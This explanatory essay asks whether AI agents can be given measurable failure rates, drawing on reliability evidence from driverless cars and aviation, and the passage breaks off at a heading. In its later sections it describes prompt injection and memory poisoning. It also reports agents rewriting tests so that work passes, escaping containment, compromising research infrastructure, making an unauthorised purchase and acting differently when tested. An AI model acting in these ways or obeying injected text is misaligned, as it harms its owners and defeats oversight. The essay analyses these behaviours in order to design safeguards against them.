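Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are now almost equal to the 275 million needed, but that figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's published rates, which combine deaths with serious injuries, imply about three such crashes. If those crashes caused one death in total, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to meet the same standard, or about 578 million if they caused two. The 2013 rate also covers motorcycles, lorries and every kind of road, so it is only a rough benchmark for taxis in cities.

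More common outcomes are much easier to measure. Waymo's cars had three crashes involving a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.03 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that cars were safe, as measured by injuries or deaths, before they went on sale. Waymo's record is now strong evidence on injuries, but most of it comes from miles driven after the company had removed the driver.

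The testing stages in current permits provide much less evidence. Completing California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark. Showing that the rate is no higher than the benchmark would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. In Utah's acne pilot, 500 prescriptions without a harmful error would rule out only rates above 0.6%.

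### Why nobody can test software to one in a billion

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical systems. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If one copy were tested continuously, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

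Correcting each fault as it appears brings software closer to the target, but progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed why in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later corrections tend to remove rarer faults. In one military control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Data from some other large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

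Fixing a fault can also introduce a worse one. The only direct way to rule this out is to run the corrected program for a long time.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what somebody with no other information should expect from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. A tester would have to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

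Running several separately written programs and combining their outputs by vote does not avoid the problem. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually do so once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably include no joint failure, and the testers could easily conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it is.

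### What engineers use instead

Aviation requires software to be developed carefully but does not require its failure rate to be measured. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this replaces a requirement nobody can verify with a method that is not sufficient to verify it. Looking back in a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they noted that some people had cited their argument in defence of this approach. They disagreed, because there was still little hard evidence of how much each recommended practice improves reliability.

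A developer's past success is limited evidence that its next system will be reliable enough. Under a simple model in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, if a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the chance that the next will succeed is 11/12, or about 92%. That is far below the confidence needed for a system that must almost never fail.

Another approach is to design the system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines did not allow an assessor to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety equipment.

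*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to calculate the benefit of such a design. It suits a system with two channels, one complex and the other so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the simple one has any fault. If the assessor's doubts about the two are unrelated, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most:

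10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6

The assessor doesn't have to show that the two channels fail independently, because a channel with no faults never fails. An agent that makes payments could have a simple channel of this kind, such as a short program that rejects any payment to an account outside a fixed list. The program would protect only against the mistakes it checks for, so it would not stop an excessive payment to an account on the list.

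### Starting with a belief about safety

A **Bayesian** method starts with a stated degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. This lets an assessor combine test results with other knowledge, but the answer can depend heavily on the starting belief. In a conservative Bayesian method, the assessor states only a few beliefs that can be defended and assumes the worst about everything else.

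*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to the RAND example. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The method assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because such a car would be the hardest to expose by testing.

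An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is safe enough starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Failure-free miles therefore have to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to improve 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

A single death greatly increases the miles needed. Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence and wants to show a rate of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.88 billion miles with one. The increase is this large because the method has to allow for the possibility that a car which meets its safety goal is almost perfect. If so, a death is strong evidence that this car does not meet the goal.

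The method is only as good as the reasons for the starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the initial confidence in a car could come from a simple safety system that brings it to a stop, because engineers can check such a system by conventional means. A language model offers no comparable basis for 90% confidence that an agent is 100 times better than it needs to be. A company that wants to start with that much confidence should base it on simple limits on what the agent can do.

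### Testing agents by the thousand

A company can test agents far faster than cars. If it runs 1,000 copies of an agent at once and each task takes ten minutes, it can complete 3,000 tasks in half an hour and 3 million in about three weeks.

Butler and Finelli recognised that fast tests help most when a system makes decisions rarely. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can expect the first failure after about 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. Fast tests did not help with flight controls, but some software agents make their most consequential decisions only a few times a day.

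Large tests are difficult because somebody has to judge each result. If a reviewer needs two minutes per task, 3,000 tasks take 100 hours. Three million would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

A program can do the judging instead, but then the company has to trust that program. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011 about simulated tests, which had become practical to run in very large numbers. With that many tests, doubts about the test equipment and the checking program matter more than the number of tests. If a checker notices only half of an agent's failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs rule out only failure rates above 0.2%, instead of 0.1%.

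A very long record without failures can even reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, but who suspects that the test results are not independent. As tests without failures accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands first rises and then falls. It falls because tests that are too easy, or a checker that misses failures, eventually become a more plausible explanation for the record than a system that reliable.

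Salako and Zhao found that an assessor can be more confident after seeing a few isolated failures than after seeing none. A company can also plant errors to test its checker, as it can with a human reviewer.

### When 3,000 runs count as 545

The rule of three requires independent tests, but repeated runs of the same task usually give similar results. If an agent reads an invoice correctly once, it will probably do so again, so ten runs on one invoice provide less information than one run on each of ten different invoices.

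Survey researchers have a standard adjustment for this. If a test contains n runs, with m runs of each task, the **effective sample size** is roughly:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how similar results are across runs of the same task. It is 0 if one run gives no information about the next beyond the agent's overall failure rate, and 1 if every run of a task has the same result.

Suppose a company tests an agent on 300 invoices, ten times each, and sees no failures in 3,000 runs. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample size is:

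3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 545

The company can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.55%, instead of 0.1%. More runs of the same invoices would hardly help:

| Test with no failures | Total runs | ρ | Effective sample size | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 invoices, ten runs each | 3,000 | 0.5 | 545 | Above 0.55% |
| 300 invoices, 100 runs each | 30,000 | 0.5 | 594 | Above 0.51% |
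| 300 invoices, ten runs each | 3,000 | 1 | 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 invoices, one run each | 3,000 | Not needed | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

The adjustment is approximate when failures are this rare, and the company cannot estimate ρ from a test with no failures. It could estimate it from tests of an earlier version that did fail, or cautiously assume that ρ is 1 and count invoices instead of runs. Even the last row is too optimistic if the 3,000 invoices come from only 20 suppliers, because invoices from one supplier probably share a layout that the agent may misread.

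Repeated runs help show whether an agent is consistent, but they are a poor way to show that its failure rate is low across different tasks.

### Tests that differ from real work

A test also has to contain the same mix of tasks as the agent's real work. Salako and Zhao's method requires each kind of input to be as likely in testing as in use.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 0.01% of ordinary invoices and 2% of those in a foreign currency. Only 1% of the test invoices are in a foreign currency, compared with 10% of the company's real ones. The agent's failure rates are:

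- **In the test:** 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.03%
- **In real work:** 0.90 × 0.01% + 0.10 × 2% ≈ 0.21%

The agent fails seven times as often in real work as in the test, yet it has about a 40% chance of completing 3,000 test invoices without a mistake. The company could avoid this mismatch by choosing test invoices at random from its recent work. If mistakes with foreign currency are especially costly, it should also test those invoices separately. It would need to see the agent complete 299 of them in a row without a mistake to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

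A failure rate measured at one company may not apply at another. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of the same operating system differed greatly from site to site, and that nobody knew how to use tests at one site to predict it at another. An agent supplier's published failure rate has the same limitation, because each customer gives the agent different documents, tools and instructions.

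### When an update makes old evidence expire

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, test results support a claim about a car's reliability only if they come from the same version of its software, so each new version needs some road testing. Pan and colleagues likewise advise retesting an agent after a change, including changes to the documents it searches.

Frequent updates can make a low failure rate impossible to demonstrate from normal use. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks a day and its supplier replaces the model every four weeks. Each version completes 2,800 tasks, so even a perfect record can rule out only failure rates above about 0.11%. Demonstrating a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tasks without a failure, which is 300 days with no update.

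The larger the change to a car, the less of the old evidence an assessor can safely keep. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing is needed, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to meet the target. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain it is no worse, another 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

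The last figure is more than the old version originally needed, because the assessor had strong reason to believe that the old version met its safety goal but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city.

For an agent with a failure-rate limit of 0.1% and the same starting beliefs, this method would require the original version to complete about 750 tasks without a failure. After an update, it would require about 200 more at 99% confidence in the update and about 1,900 at 80%. A company might reasonably be 99% confident after correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt. It would have much less reason to be after replacing the model, because a new model can do better on average and still fail at tasks the old one handled.

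The quickest way to check an agent after an update is to rerun a stored set of tests, which may take less than an hour. But if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes those tests, passing them becomes weaker evidence of how it will do on other tasks. For each release, the company should therefore add new tasks from recent work and not show them to the developers until the agent has attempted them.

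## Can an agent doing open-ended tasks be given a failure rate?

Testing produces a failure rate only if the tester can define one task, what counts as failing it, and which tasks the result covers. These definitions are fairly settled for cars, because driving is a single task, miles are a natural unit for it, and almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad and fatal crashes are worse. But a software agent may rename files and then negotiate with a supplier, and these tasks differ in how long they take, how much harm a mistake can do, and what counts as success.

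### Failures per hour or per task

Suppose an agent fails on 2% of its tasks, and each task takes ten minutes. It attempts six tasks an hour, so its failure rate is:

6 × 0.02 = 0.12 failures per hour

If one failure in 1,000 is severe, the rate of severe failures is:

0.12 × 0.001 = 1.2 × 10^-4 per hour

The agent's failure rate is not fairly comparable to aviation's strictest limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, though it is 120,000 times higher. Aviation's limit applies to failures that usually destroy the aircraft, while a severe failure for this agent might be a $5,000 payment to the wrong account. The limit also covers one failure condition at a time, whereas the agent's rate adds up everything that can go wrong. And engineers calculate the aviation figure from the failure rates of physical parts, leaving out software and crew mistakes, which an agent's failures mostly resemble.

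Hours are also a poor unit for an agent's work. Agents typically finish a task several times faster than people do, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If a supplier cuts the agent's time per task from ten minutes to one, the hourly rate of severe failures rises tenfold, even though the agent does no more harm per task.

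Counting by task avoids this problem. The agent has a severe failure in one task in 50,000, so a company that gives it 200 tasks a day should expect a severe failure about every 250 days. A manager can use that figure only while the tasks stay similar.

The failure rate also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If an agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets ten wrong, a company could report ten failures in 1,000 tasks or one failure in one task. METR sensibly counts a piece of work as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are 1,000 one-hour tasks.

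### One agent with many failure rates

An agent's average success rate depends heavily on what people ask it to do. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on the work its researchers delegate to agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). At those rates, agents given nine checks for every coding task would succeed about 74% of the time, while agents given nine coding tasks for every check would succeed about 30%.

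The mix of tasks also changes over time. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers were delegating different tasks by October, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement.

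A driving company faces the same difficulty when it moves its cars from suburbs to city centres. It can at least describe the change by listing streets, speeds and weather, whereas nobody has an equally good list of what makes one research task harder than another.

### Who decides whether a task succeeded?

The October figures count only tasks that an agent finished without help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, from January to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention. A researcher who wants the work done may reasonably call these tasks successes, but they are failures for a company deciding whether the researcher can stop supervising the agent.

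An agent's failure rate depends just as much on the standard its work must meet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability. An employer with a lower standard might have accepted some of the same work.

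For some tasks, only an expert's opinion can settle whether the work is good. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 now score "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is progress, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because two researchers could disagree about a borderline design without either being wrong.

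A task recorded as a success can also turn out later to be a failure. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports. Mathematicians found these errors sooner than a company might discover a bad business decision. A company therefore has to set a date for judging each task. Thirty days might be long enough for a customer to complain about a refund, but a year might be too short to judge a change to the company's pricing.

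### What happened when researchers measured reliability directly

Rabanser and colleagues don't try to summarise an agent in one failure rate. They measure four properties that recur in the safety engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness** is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
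- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its results.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations do.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, changing bookings and issuing refunds under a written policy. GAIA's 165 tasks are more open-ended and require the agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, rearranged the data and made tools fail 20% of the time.

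They score the consistency of results on each task as:

(2p − 1)^2

Here p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time.

Two agents can each succeed in 60% of attempts but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds in three attempts out of five on every task, its consistency is (0.2)^2, or 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the six tasks it can do, but could not safely leave the second alone with any of the ten.

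Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the structured tasks in τ-bench and barely at all on the more open-ended tasks in GAIA. The researchers suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier to achieve on structured tasks, and that open-ended ones offer more ways to fail. That is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how the team ran them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of open-endedness.

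Some of the detailed results are more useful for deciding about supervision. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was rephrased. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. But on GAIA they were no better than older models at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right, and some were worse. If an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and is right 70% of the time, its confidence matches its success rate perfectly but gives no clue about which results to check, so the agent can't be trusted to call a person when it needs one.

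The study used only one agent design for each set of tasks, and an AI model judged the safety violations. The τ-bench results cover only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors. If repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result, finding no violations on any of the 26 would rule out only violation rates above about 11%. The study also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may be more reliable than the models it tested.

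One objection is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because a capable enough agent will also be reliable. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can always be confident. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that real agents are far from perfect. However, the objection also applies to some imperfect agents. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time can surprise its owner in only one task out of 1,000, however inconsistent it is. That is good enough for many kinds of work, but not when the remaining failure might delete a database.

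A second objection is that consistency can be undesirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is little use. The researchers agree and let users leave out measures that don't suit the work. This is reasonable, but two companies that leave out different measures could correctly report different reliability scores for the same agent.

### How long a task can agents complete?

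METR compares tasks of different sizes by measuring how long each would take a human expert. An agent's **50% time horizon** is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. These horizons measure task difficulty, not how long the agent can run without help.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By early 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

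Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear instructions and can mostly be scored automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for comparable models. Naam estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available in September 2026, and his ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

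The true gap may be smaller, because Naam had to convert scores from a general capability index into METR's units, and because some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone. But even a large correction would leave a wide gap, and OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. A company deciding whether to remove a supervisor should therefore give far more weight to results on its own work than to a published horizon.

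Human time is also an imprecise measure of difficulty. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the speed of improvement hardly changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. A rate of failures per hour of human work would therefore mean different things for short and long tasks.

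The success rate at a 50% horizon is also an average, and the rates for individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company could recognise in advance the tasks on which the agent always succeeds, it could use the agent for those and keep people on the others.

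### The march of nines

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for most unsupervised work. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

Extrapolation is a poor substitute for measurement because the result depends heavily on the model chosen. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer. A curve of that shape through GPT-5's two horizons gives 99% success on tasks of about 30 seconds. A simpler model, in which the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, gives about two minutes from the same 50% horizon. That is a fourfold difference at 99% success, and the difference would be much larger at 99.99%.

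In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who previously led the development of Tesla's driver-assistance software, applied a lesson from his work on cars to agents. He called progress a "march of nines", in which each additional nine takes about as much work as the last. Each step, such as from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, removes nine out of ten remaining failures. If Karpathy is right, a demonstration that works 90% of the time may come early in a long project, since reaching 99.999% would take four more steps, each requiring about the same amount of work.

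One reply is that agents are improving so fast that the steps will not take long. METR found that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If GPT-5's curve keeps its shape as models improve, failures on a task of fixed length would fall to a tenth after about four doublings of the horizon. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months, which implies about 16 months per nine. Cotra describes slower growth from 2019 through 2025, a little less than two doublings a year, which implies more than two years per nine.

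This calculation supports Karpathy's claim as much as it counters it, because each additional nine of reliability still takes as long as the one before. It also assumes that a trend measured at 50% and 80% success will continue at success rates nobody has measured, on work much messier than METR's tasks.

An agent doesn't have to reach the required reliability on its own. In a day, an engineer can write a short program that blocks payments to unknown accounts, which can prevent nearly all failures of that kind. Engineers can seldom do the same for a car, since no short program can determine whether a left turn is safe.

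### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Random testing assumes that difficult cases turn up by chance. An agent that reads emails and web pages will also meet text that someone wrote to mislead it, which is called **prompt injection**. For example, an attacker might add a line to an invoice telling the agent to send the money to a different account. The agent may obey, because it receives both its owner's instructions and the invoice as text.

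Even if an agent obeys only one in 1,000 malicious instructions, an attacker who tries 3,000 different versions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. Ordinary road hazards such as ice are different because nobody places them where a particular car is most likely to skid.

The harm can also appear long after the attack. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted false information in the documents an agent searches or in its stored memory, where it could influence later actions. A tester who watched only the session of the attack might see nothing wrong.

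The rate of failures caused by deliberate attacks depends on how many people attack the agent, how skilled they are and how much they could gain. It could rise a hundredfold the day someone publishes a working attack, even if the agent hasn't changed. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measurements, so a company that relies on their scores has to deal with attacks separately.

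Aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is more useful here than its probability limits. A company can assume that its agent will someday obey a hostile instruction, and limit what the agent could then do. It should still hire people to attack the agent before release, since an attack that succeeds on the third attempt is a strong reason not to release it. If every attack fails, that result depends on the testers' skill as well as the agent's resistance.

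### When nothing is broken and nobody has attacked

Some agents break rules even when nothing has malfunctioned and no one is attacking them. An agent that must get a program to pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. The result looks like a success, so an ordinary count of failures won't include it.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for agents in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, based on runs through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

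Even a carefully measured cheating rate would apply only to the tasks in the test, because a company's work may offer an agent more or fewer opportunities to cheat. The rate also would not measure how much harm the cheating did.

Agents have also overstepped their limits in more serious ways. Pan and colleagues cite tests of cyber abilities in which agents broke out of their containment or used an available connection to affect real systems, with the ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI shut down a service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation.

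Such behaviour is hard to turn into a failure rate. The cyber tests used weaker safeguards than usual, so even a full count of the violations would not show how often an agent would commit them in ordinary work.

An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a brake cannot do. If a system can recognise a test, the tester has to show that its good results will continue in real use.

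Pan and colleagues treat actions outside an agent's authority as a separate level of failure from wrong answers and broken tools. They accept that training can encourage good conduct but argue against counting the agent itself as the control. That is the right approach for rare, severe misconduct, because one case will probably do serious damage before a company has seen enough of them to estimate a rate.

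### Giving an agent an operational design domain

The driving analogy is much stronger if a company first restricts the tasks its agent will do. No driverless car has a failure rate for driving in general, either. Waymo's published comparison covers particular cities and leaves out freeways. Its engineers made the problem manageable by choosing where the cars would drive.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, borrow an approach from ISO 21448, a car safety standard, in which the developer defines an operational design domain, detects when the system has left it, and triggers a safe fallback. For an agent, the domain would consist of the tasks it may accept, the tools it may call and the permissions each tool has. Al-Refai and colleagues see this as a step towards graded certification like that of aircraft and cars, where more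 dangerous uses require more demanding evidence. They surveyed work on power grids, vehicles, supercomputing and communication networks, and found no standard way to evaluate agents for such a scheme.

Pan and colleagues' rule is a good one: the company should describe the agent's work as carefully as it would for a junior employee, but restrict its access as if it were an untrusted program. Independent checks that the agent cannot waive should enforce those limits.

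Detecting the limits of the domain is harder for an agent than for a car, which can measure its speed and location. An agent may have to judge whether an angry message is a refund request, a legal threat or both, and the results on GAIA suggest that agents are not good at recognising their own likely mistakes. The limits should therefore depend as far as possible on facts that a simple program can check, such as an amount, a date or an account number.

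### An example with capped refunds

Consider an online shop that receives 100 refund requests a day. Customers explain what went wrong and may attach a photograph. The agent reads each request and decides whether the shop's policy allows a refund. A conventional program then releases the money only if:

- the order cost no more than $50 and arrived within the last 30 days;
- the money goes back to the card that paid for the order;
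- the shop has not already refunded the order;
- the day's refunds stay within $1,500.

Everything else goes to the staff. A refund can usually wait until morning, so handing over the case is a safe fallback.

The shop can now specify all four parts of a reliability bar. The domain is the set of requests that meet the program's conditions, about 70 a day. A failure is a refund that the policy forbids or a refusal of one that it allows. The shop might accept wrong decisions on 1% of requests, which is about five a week. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that, it would need 299 correct decisions in a row on randomly chosen requests, equal to a little more than four days' requests. To show the same for 0.1%, it would need about 3,000, or six weeks' requests.

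The worst case no longer depends on the failure rate. If the agent approved every request, or a customer found a message that it always obeyed, the shop would lose at most $1,500 that day. A fraudster would also have to buy something first and could get back no more than they paid.

This protection exists because the program enforces the limit. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids an airline's agent to process refunds above $500 without a supervisor. The agent cannot break this rule if the payment system enforces it, but if the rule appears only in the agent's instructions, the company has to count any violation as another failure.

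The limits don't stop an agent from promising a customer a refund that the program will never pay. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The shop could prevent such errors by limiting the agent to prepared replies, though customers with unusual problems would find them frustrating. The shop may also miss wrongful refusals, which cost it nothing at the time, unless it checks a sample and lets customers appeal to a person.

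The shop also gives up much of the agent's usefulness. Suppose the staff need two minutes for each of the 70 simple requests and ten minutes for each of the other 30. The agent then handles 70% of the requests but saves only 140 of the 440 minutes, or 32%. Raising the limits to $200 per order and $6,000 a day might let it handle another 15 requests, which would increase the saving to 66% but quadruple the most the shop could lose in a day. The shop could raise the limits once it has evidence from the smaller domain, and it should test the larger orders separately because they may attract more fraud.

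An ordinary web form could check the price and the date, but it could not read a customer's explanation or see from a photograph that a cup arrived broken, so even an agent this restricted is useful. But the restrictions remove much of what makes agents attractive, including the freedom to solve a problem in a way nobody planned, and a sceptic could say that it is hardly an agent.

### Work that resists a narrow domain

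Now suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why sales fell last month and fix the problem. Nobody can list in advance the situations it will meet. The cause might be a broken payment page, a competitor's discount or a change in the weather, and each would call for different actions.

Restricting the tools helps less here because harm can come from a combination of permitted actions. An agent allowed to read customer records and post on the shop's help forum could publish a customer's address using only permitted tools. If it has 20 tools and makes ten calls, there are about ten trillion possible sequences, so the shop can test each tool but only a tiny fraction of the sequences.

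A failure rate for this job would be an average over an unknown mix of tasks, and whether each task succeeded would be a matter of opinion. The shop could still limit the harm by giving the agent a copy of the sales data without names or addresses, no internet access and no means of changing the website. The agent would write a report, and a person would decide what to do about it. The agent could work overnight without supervision, but the shop would still need someone able to judge whether its explanations were good or merely convincing.

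## What if many copies of an agent fail together?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one fails each day. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all 10,000 fail on the same day about once every 27 years, and none fail on other days. Both cases average one failure a day, and the company cannot distinguish the two cases by testing a single copy.

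The risk depends heavily on whether the copies fail together. Suppose the company's staff can repair ten failures a day. If the copies fail independently, the chance of more than ten failures in one day is about one in 100 million. If they all fail together, one day of failures would leave the staff with nearly three years of repairs.

Correlation also makes a good record misleading. The perfectly correlated fleet has about a 69% chance of running for ten years without a failure. By then it would have completed 36.5 million agent-days, and under the rule of three that record would be evidence that the failure rate is below one in 12 million. The true rate is one in 10,000. The estimate is wrong because it counts each agent-day as a separate test, when all the copies were repeating the same test each day.

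In a **common-cause failure**, a single cause makes several supposedly separate parts or copies fail together. Engineers often model this with a **beta factor**, the share of a part's failures that come from a shared cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI agents. If the beta factor in the example is 10%, the company sees about nine isolated failures every ten days, and the whole fleet fails about once in 274 years. After two years of operation, the company could not tell this fleet from one with no shared causes, so it has to look for shared causes directly.

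### How aircraft engineers look for shared causes

In a **common mode analysis**, engineers check each pair of parts that a fault tree treats as independent against a list of things the two might share, such as a power supply, a type of chip, a program, a written requirement or a mechanic who services both. They then remove any shared element or show that it cannot disable both parts.

Engineers also check whether two parts are so close together that one leak could reach both, and whether an outside event such as a fire or a burst tyre could destroy both.

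A company could do the same for an agent and the second agent that reviews its work. The two agents might share a model, a prompt, a password or a data centre. Even if different developers built them, both might read the same out-of-date price list. Tunctürk and colleagues make this point about chains of agents, where copies of the last agent cannot correct an error they all receive from an earlier stage.

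Common mode analysis protects a single aircraft, but a design error can also affect every aircraft of one type. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time. False readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The two sensor faults were separate events, but the software that turned a false reading into repeated nose-down commands was on every 737 MAX. Regulators therefore grounded the whole fleet, and the FAA let it fly again only in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors. Similarly, if a company's agents all run on one model and that model proves dangerous, the company may have to switch off every agent, including those that have never failed.

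### Separately written programs with the same failures

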